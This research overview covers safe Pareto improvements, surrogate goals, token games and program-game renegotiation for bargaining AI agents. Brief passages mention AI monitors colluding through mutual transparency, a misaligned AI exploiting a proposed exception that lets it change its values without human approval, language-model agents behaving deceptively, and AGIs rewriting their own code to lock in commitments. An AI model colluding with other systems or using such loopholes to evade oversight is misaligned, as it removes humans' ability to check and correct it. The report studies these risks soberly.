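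Surrogates are harder to use when there are many agents. Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, a threat to make Alice's sphere pressures only Alice, while a threat to her life still pressures the whole family, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. The relatives would have to coordinate their surrogates, which is itself a selection problem.

### Safe Pareto improvements

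*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalised the idea from threats to any game that principals delegate to agents. By default, each principal tells its agent to play the game as well as it can. The principals can instead agree to give different instructions, which may forbid some actions and tell the agents to value outcomes differently from their principals. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if they are certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the default instructions would. An SPI is strict if there is also some chance that a principal does better.

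The word "certain" matters because the principals may have no idea how their agents would play. They delegated because they couldn't evaluate the game well themselves, and they may disagree about who would have won. If they could calculate what each should expect from the default, they could agree on a lottery that gave both more.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each leaves the decision to its own commission. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and in either case it can send the military (DM, RM) or only the country's leader (DL, RL). An armed country can invade an unarmed one.

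| | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RL | Bobbesia: DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Aliceland: DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other does, so by default both commissions choose between DM and RM. They may both choose DM, which would result in war.

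The two parliaments can improve on this without deciding who should get the desert. They tell their commissions to choose only between DL and RL, and to treat a clash between the leaders (DL, DL) as though it were worth −3 to each side. For the commissions, the new game has the same payoffs as the choice between DM and RM. If they would have gone to war, they now both send their leaders to demand the desert, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before. For example, if each commission would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know this probability to know that neither country will be worse off.

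Each parliament must make its instruction depend on the other's, because if Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its army. So each parliament instructs the commission to play the new game if the other parliament gives the same instruction, and to play DM otherwise.

The argument rests on two assumptions about the agents:

- They never play a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and removing such actions from the game doesn't change how they play.
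- They play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if relabelling the actions, and rescaling each player's payoffs or adding a constant to them, turns one into the other.

Both assumptions are weaker than assuming that the agents play a particular equilibrium. But the second may be less likely to hold for language models than for ideal players. The experiments in the previous section showed that a model's criterion of fairness can change with how the decision is posed, and a model that treats a "military" demand differently from a "diplomatic" one would break the guarantee.

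Finding an SPI can also be difficult. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

### Token games

The countries in the Demand Game must be able to check that the commissions really dislike a clash of leaders as much as war. Such a check may require detailed insight into how an agent makes decisions, and is hardly possible if the principals play for themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids the need for such insight by relying only on promises that outsiders can check by watching what the players do.

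In their scheme, the players first play a "token game". Each secretly writes an action on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The players have committed in advance to respond to each combination of papers with particular actions in the real game, or with a lottery between actions. The token game is an SPI if it has the same structure as the original and each of its outcomes is at least as good for both players as the corresponding outcome of the original. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether an SPI exists, provided that the players can use lotteries.

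The later paper *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the players pay each other. Its example, Chicken with Concede, gives player 2 an extra option.

| | Player 2: Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by default it never concedes. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, 8, which the players can use to achieve an improvement. In the token game, they choose only between Dare and Swerve, and each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5.

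| Written on the papers | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| 1 Dare, 2 Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| 1 Swerve, 2 Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

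Halving every payoff and adding 2.5 doesn't change either player's preferences, even between gambles. So they should play the token game as they would have played the original, and neither can end up worse off.

The token game keeps a 5/12 chance of a real crash because its players act on their true preferences. A double Dare has to remain bad for them, or they would both dare more often. In the Demand Game, the parliaments could instead tell their commissions to treat a harmless outcome as a disaster. Token games are easier to verify, but they can't remove all the damage.

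Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on two-player games with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1, using 50,000 games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. They also tried token games in which players can promise to destroy some of their own payoff ("money burning").

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which each player can gain from an SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% |
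| New instructions to agents, as in the Demand Game | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| New instructions with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments make token games useful in far more cases, but in 71 per cent of the games where an SPI then exists, it can help only one player. One example is Asymmetric Chicken, which has the payoffs above without Concede, except that player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while player 2 swerves. The best SPI raises player 1's payoff in a crash from −9 to −6 and leaves player 2 with −9, so player 2 has no reason to oppose it or put effort into it. The percentages also describe random games, not the bargaining problems that AI agents are likely to face.

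### Selling the risk of a crash

Ordinary symmetric Chicken (the game above without Concede) has no SPI even with payments between the players. Every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6, the most the game allows, so the players can't raise one player's payoff without lowering the other's. The payoffs 5, 3 and 1 must therefore stay the same. A rescaling that leaves several different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so the crash must stay at −9 too. If the players replaced only the crash, say with 3 each, daring would become the better choice whatever the other did. Both would then dare and get 3, and a player who would have won 5 without the agreement would be worse off.

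Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by bringing in an outsider. The players commit to swerving in the real game whatever they write on their papers, so each gets 3. They then make payments that reproduce the original game's payoffs for the moves they wrote down. If one wrote Dare and the other wrote Swerve, the player who wrote Swerve pays the other 2, leaving the Dare player with 5 and the Swerve player with 1. If both wrote Dare, each must end up with −9, so each gives away 12.

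The players can't keep this 24 without changing their incentives, but they can sell it in advance. They create a security that pays its holder 24 if both write Dare and nothing otherwise. A bettor who expects each player to write Dare with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, values it at 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. The players split the price equally, regardless of what they later write. If the bettor pays 2/3 and is right about the probabilities, the players' combined expected payoff rises from 16/3 to 6, as much as if they never crashed.

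This method works for almost any game in which some outcomes waste value, as long as somebody thinks the waste is possible. But the bettor profits from a clash, so it must have no way to influence the players. The players must not make any other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They must also not learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it what the bettor expects. The model also assumes that they are able to pay, which they must be for the method to work. If no outsider will buy, two separate pairs of players could swap their securities.

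### Will the agents bargain as they did before?

The two assumptions about agents concern how agents play once their principals have chosen and trained them. They don't cover how principals choose or train agents when they know that an SPI will be in place.

In the Demand Game, a clash of leaders does the countries little real harm, so each parliament would like its own commission to demand the desert every time. Suppose Bobbesia appoints a commission known always to do so. Aliceland's commission, which must count a clash as −3, yields, and Aliceland gets 0, whereas without the agreement it could have expected 0.75 at the symmetric equilibrium. The supposedly safe improvement has made Aliceland worse off, and a parliament that foresees this may refuse to sign. Even if nobody plans it, aggressive negotiators will spread once clashes do little harm if principals keep the negotiators who win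 most often.

The reply is that SPIs can work even when everyone knows about them, as long as whoever decides how hard to bargain faces the altered payoffs. For instance, two companies could sign a contract to pay their lawyers only according to the altered game. The lawyers may know why, and a client may beg its lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer still loses money in a clash. Similarly, an agent that adopts a surrogate goal bases all its later decisions on that goal. This seems right about decisions made after the change, but a client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer to begin with. Likewise, an AI developer would have to show that it hadn't trained its agent to be more aggressive in anticipation of the change.

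An agent may also refuse a good SPI to look tough and get better terms next time. This is most likely when agents meet repeatedly and don't know each other's payoffs, and it has no simple remedy.

People may often use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without noticing, as when rivals fight to first blood instead of to the death. AI agents could make more use of them if they can make more credible commitments and show each other how they will behave. That isn't always desirable, since an SPI is safe only for the parties to it. Two companies that found a way to avoid a costly price war would benefit at their customers' expense.

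### Which improvement should they choose?

A game may have several SPIs, and the players may prefer different ones, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. In Chicken with Concede, for example, the players could instead add 2 to each of player 1's payoffs and leave player 2's unchanged, or do the reverse. If all four outcomes were equally likely, both players would prefer the original scheme, which gives each an average gain of 2.5. But a player who is sure of winning 5 would still get 5 under the original scheme, so it would rather have the extra 2. If both players are sure of winning, each prefers the scheme that adds 2 to its own payoffs.

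Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make such conflicts more common and more severe in their random games. Among games in which each player can gain from new instructions to agents, the two players' favourite SPIs coincide 97 per cent of the time without payments and 39 per cent with them. For token games, the figures are 61 and 37 per cent. When the favourites differ, a player who accepts the other's favourite gets on average 46 per cent of the most it could gain from new instructions without payments, and 7 per cent with them. For token games, the share falls from 15 to 9 per cent. This makes sense, because payments let one player take gains that would otherwise have gone to the other.

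These figures assume that both players consider every outcome of the original game equally likely. Players who each expect to win can disagree where players who consider all outcomes equally likely would not, as Chicken with Concede shows. Players may also misstate their beliefs to get a better SPI.

Still, disagreement over SPIs can be less serious than disagreement over the original prize. In some games, every SPI that the players can't improve on further removes most of the harm from the worst outcome, so either side would gain a lot by accepting the other's choice of SPI. But if both hold out, they play the original game with the same risk of disaster as before.

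### Why compare an SPI only with the default?

An SPI is better for everyone than the default instructions, but a principal has other options. Aliceland could tell its commission to play DM no matter what. If Bobbesia's commission learns of this and responds in its own interest, it plays RM and Aliceland gets 2, more than the average of 1 it would get from the SPI at the symmetric equilibrium. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs, because showing that an option beats the default doesn't show that a principal should choose it.

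Part of the answer is that the SPI can be an equilibrium. If Bobbesia has given the conditional instruction described above and Aliceland insists on DM, Bobbesia plays DM too and Aliceland gets −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can sustain any SPI, provided that the default gives each player at least what the others cannot prevent it from getting. But equilibrium alone is no reason to choose the SPI over other agreements, because the same kind of threat can sustain many of them, including a lottery that awards Aliceland the desert nine times in ten. Bobbesia would average 0.2 from this lottery and could get no more than 0 by refusing it.

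Oesterheld and Conitzer give a further reason to choose SPIs, which applies to games in which only one player can make detailed commitments. If that player commits to whatever suits it best and expects the other to adapt, the other may retaliate when the commitment leaves it worse off than the default, either because it has bound itself to do so or to protect its reputation. In experiments with the ultimatum game, people often settle on an equal split, although a responder who cared only about money would accept even a tiny share. By contrast, a player benefits from a reputation for accepting SPIs, since they never leave it worse off than the default.

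This makes the default a natural baseline, but only against counterparts that would punish a worse offer. An agent that expects the other side to back down still has a reason to insist on its own terms. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) therefore ask what each agent would choose given its own beliefs. The agents in their model use programs that can renegotiate when their first demands clash.

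## Do transparency and binding commitments lead self-interested agents to avoid conflict?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play an ordinary game on their behalf. The programs read each other's code before choosing their moves. Submitting a program is a conditional commitment because it fixes in advance how the player will respond to any program the other side might submit.

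Such commitments can solve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both then cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would defect. But this program is fragile, since it defects against a program with slightly different code, even one that would cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more robust program called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate if the length limit is high enough, although this condition may seem circular.

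### Disclosing secrets on condition

Private information can also prevent a deal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The territory is worth 1, and a war would subtract 0.1 from each side's payoff. Country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 believes there is a one in four chance that it is strong.

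Country 1 makes a single offer. A strong country 2 would accept a share of 0.5 and a weak one would accept 0.1, since that is what each expects from war. If country 1 offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.1, there is a 0.75 chance that country 2 is weak and accepts, which leaves country 1 with 0.9, and a 0.25 chance that country 2 is strong and fights a war worth 0.3 to country 1. The average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. So country 1 makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

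Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack by surprise. Once country 2 had proved its strength, country 1 would offer it at most 0.5, so country 2 would gain nothing from the inspection and then suffer the attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player condition both its disclosures and its actions on the other's commitment. Country 2 could admit the inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point and to offer country 2 a share of 0.6 if it is strong. Each country then gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

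Their folk theorem generalises this. The players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure against opponents who punish it and tell it nothing. Each player commits to disclose its information and carry out the deal if the others have made matching commitments. If one player has not, the rest withhold their information from that player and punish it. Without verified disclosure, a deal must also give no player a reason to lie, and in some settings no efficient deal meets that condition.

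The theorem shows that efficient equilibria exist, but not which one the players will choose. Any share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both countries than a war against a strong country 2. If country 1 commits to a share of 0.55 and country 2 commits to 0.65, each treats the other as a violator and carries out the punishment.

### Racing to commit

Agents that can bind themselves may want to do so before they learn much about each other. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with Chicken. In the standard version from the first section, a driver who sees that the other has thrown out the steering wheel will swerve and get −1. A driver who throws out the wheel without looking gets 1 if the other driver looks. Who commits "first" depends on what each agent knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent can therefore lose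 by studying its counterpart too carefully before it commits.

Agents that make binding commitments without first looking at each other's can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each commit to punishing bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. This can happen even if the two solutions differ only slightly.

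One objection is that intelligent agents would see commitment races coming. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing earlier, when it knows less. Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats. But an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, might be harder to retaliate against and might care less about its reputation. An AGI gullible enough to rush into commitments may be too gullible to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it, and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

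*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating its counterpart until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the method could stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

Self-interested agents can have a reason to leave an escape clause out of a binding commitment, even if the clause could help them avoid conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR posted in April 2026, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. Each could promise to drop its demand on finding an incompatible one, but the other could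 exploit that promise by demanding a lot.

### How agents that read each other's code can still clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can still end up in conflict even when they can read each other's code instantly and perfectly. In their Scheduling Game, two principals have AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants pick the same slot.

| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
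|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 expects one of two programs from player 2. The stubborn program always picks Slot 2. The yielding program picks Slot 1 if player 1's program is "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. If player 1 submits "always Slot 1", it gets 3 against the yielding program and 0 against the stubborn one. With any other program, it gets at most 1 against either. So player 1 should submit "always Slot 1" if it thinks the chance of meeting the yielding program is above one in three.

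If player 2 reasons in the same way, it submits "always Slot 2", and both principals get 0. Each program could read the other, but neither uses what it reads. Each principal chose the best program given its beliefs about the other, but those beliefs were wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues use subjective equilibrium, which only requires each choice to be best given the principal's beliefs, because the stronger standard of Nash equilibrium would rule out such mistakes from the start.

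### Programs that renegotiate

Their remedy is to keep each player's original program as a default and add a procedure for clashes. In the simplest version, each program checks whether the other can also renegotiate and works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they play that instead, so they might replace an outcome of 0, 0 with a meeting in Slot 3. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

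This is a safe Pareto improvement, but it brings back the SPI selection problem. If player 1's program names 3, 1 as the improvement and player 2's names 1, 3, the meeting still doesn't happen. The full version therefore lets each program accept a set of outcomes:

1. Each program checks that the other uses the same kind of procedure. If not, it plays its default.
2. Both programs work out the result of playing the two defaults against each other.
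3. If that result is inefficient, each program gives a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. Every outcome in the set must be at least as good for both players as the default result, and the set can depend on how the other program renegotiates.
4. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that the players cannot both improve on within it. If they don't overlap, the default result stands.

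Suppose player 1's program accepts (3, 1) and every outcome that is no better than this for either player. If player 2's program accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1, the best outcome both programs accept is (1, 1). If player 2's program accepts any improvement on (0, 0), player 1 still gets 3. Player 1 therefore avoids conflict in the first case without giving up its best result in the second.

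The players still have to use the same rule in step 4, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to fight over which one. Two programs that would reach an agreement under one rule can reach the same agreement under another by narrowing their sets to that single outcome, so the choice of rule need not favor either player.

### What the theorem guarantees

A game's Pareto meet minimum gives each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, this is 1 for each player. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player can expand any renegotiating program in a way that, by its own beliefs, never leaves it worse off. If both players do this, each gets at least its Pareto meet minimum payoff. This holds even if they disagree about what split is fair or have inaccurate beliefs about each other.

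How far each player expands the set of outcomes it accepts depends on the result the original programs would have reached. If they would have reached (0, 0), player 1 also accepts every outcome from (1, 1) to (3, 1), using lotteries for the payoffs in between. These outcomes give player 2 exactly its minimum payoff of 1. Player 2 likewise accepts every outcome from (1, 1) to (1, 3).

To see why player 1 cannot lose by expanding its set, hold player 2's program fixed:

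- If player 2's set contains none of the added outcomes, nothing changes.
- If it contains some of them and the programs had previously failed to agree, they now agree on one that is at least as good for both players as the clash.
- If they had already agreed on something, the added outcomes are at least as good for both players as that agreement. The theorem assumes a rule that never responds to such additions by choosing something worse for either player.

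The same argument applies to player 2. When both expand their sets after a clash, both sets include (1, 1), so the programs can no longer end at (0, 0). The theorem also assumes that a player who is indifferent between a larger and a smaller set chooses the larger one.

The sets have to depend on the other program because player 1 could lose by accepting (1, 1) from everybody. Suppose player 1's original program would have secured payoffs of (2, 0.8) against some counterpart. If it also accepted (1, 1), the rule might select that outcome, and player 1 would lose a full point. The expanded program avoids this because, against this counterpart, it adds only outcomes from (2, 1) to (3, 1).

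How much the guarantee helps depends on the game. It ensures that a player does no worse than if it had given in completely. In standard Chicken, this limits each driver's loss to 1 instead of 10. In the Scheduling Game, it secures a total of only 2, while either side's favourite slot would produce 4.

A higher guarantee would require player 1 to accept outcomes that give player 2 more than 1, such as (2, 2). But a player 2 that would otherwise have accepted (3, 1) could then remove that outcome from its own set to get (2, 2), so player 1's generosity would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 2.

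More rounds of renegotiation don't solve this. Even if the programs must make some improvement in every round, each player may expect the other to concede almost everything by the end. Both then concede as little as possible and end up with payoffs just above 1, 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that some beliefs consistent with their assumptions can keep the players arbitrarily close to the minimum. Agents with more favourable beliefs could do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

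### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the players commit independently, which excludes commitment races. In reality, an agent might broadcast its commitment first to influence the other's choice. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument survives without this assumption, but says this needs more precise checking. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, each agent must also either believe that its own choice is negligible evidence about the other's, which two copies of the same model could hardly believe, or ignore such evidence.

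It is also a strong assumption that agents can read each other's code perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent may be able to query another model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company built it. In their experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation even when the transparency was incomplete, but they used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players don't disagree about how to cooperate. They also warn that AI agents meant to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that somebody could modify a program after the other side has inspected it.

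Even an agent that can fully inspect its counterpart's program has to establish how that program would have responded to programs it never meets. Otherwise the agent can't tell whether its counterpart has raised its demands because it expects to renegotiate. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify, since the other side would need to check only that the agent's goal had changed.

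The most doubtful assumption is that nobody will punish an agent for being willing to renegotiate. The argument for it is that counterparts have no reason to bargain harder in response if the agent offers a fallback only to those that don't. DiGiovanni accepts that an agent afraid of being exploited may check only whether its counterpart uses SPIs, rather than studying it in detail, and that it might then refuse to use SPIs itself and bargain harder against everyone who does.

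The other objection is that the published procedure offers the fallback to any program that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively it bargains. Suppose player 2 can settle for an outcome that gives each player 2, or hold out for one that gives it 3 and player 1 only 1. If a failed attempt leaves player 2 with 0, holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two in three. With a guaranteed fallback of 1, a chance above one in two is enough. The natural fix is to withhold the fallback from programs that bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed it formally.

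### Keeping demands from rising

As with Bobbesia's aggressive commission in the previous section, an SPI may encourage one side to demand more, which gives the other a reason to refuse it. The agenda proposes two possible safeguards:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

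An agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part meets the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known the counterpart would not take part.

Participation independence holds automatically in the model, because the players choose their programs independently and a renegotiating program makes the same initial demand either way. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, this is enough to make each player prefer an SPI. DiGiovanni is less sure why counterparts would require foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage of foreknowledge independence is that the agent doesn't raise its demands because it expects the other side to use SPIs, which would make conflict more likely if the other side didn't.

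### Closing off the option too early

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake, for example by hastily committing to a fixed demand that leaves no room for renegotiation. The order of commitments may also matter, because a surrogate goal restrains only the decisions an agent makes after adopting it. An agent that sets its demands first and leaves the surrogate goal to a successor therefore risks nothing by demanding too much.

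Safety rules could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks it would add minimal risk. The exception would need careful wording, though, because a misaligned AI might try to use it as a loophole.

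CLR plans to test whether models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs, fail to suggest SPIs where they would clearly help, or make mistakes when reasoning about them. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for the first tests and describes what should count as a clear failure. DiGiovanni's impression so far is that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, although they help with some tasks.

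Some experiments have tested related abilities. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a study by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner in which language-model agents that could inspect each other's programs behaved both cooperatively and deceptively. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares ways of giving a model a surrogate goal by measuring how closely the modified model's responses to threats against that goal match the original model's responses to ordinary threats. It also checks whether the modification has the unwanted side effect of changing how often the model gives in to pointless threats.
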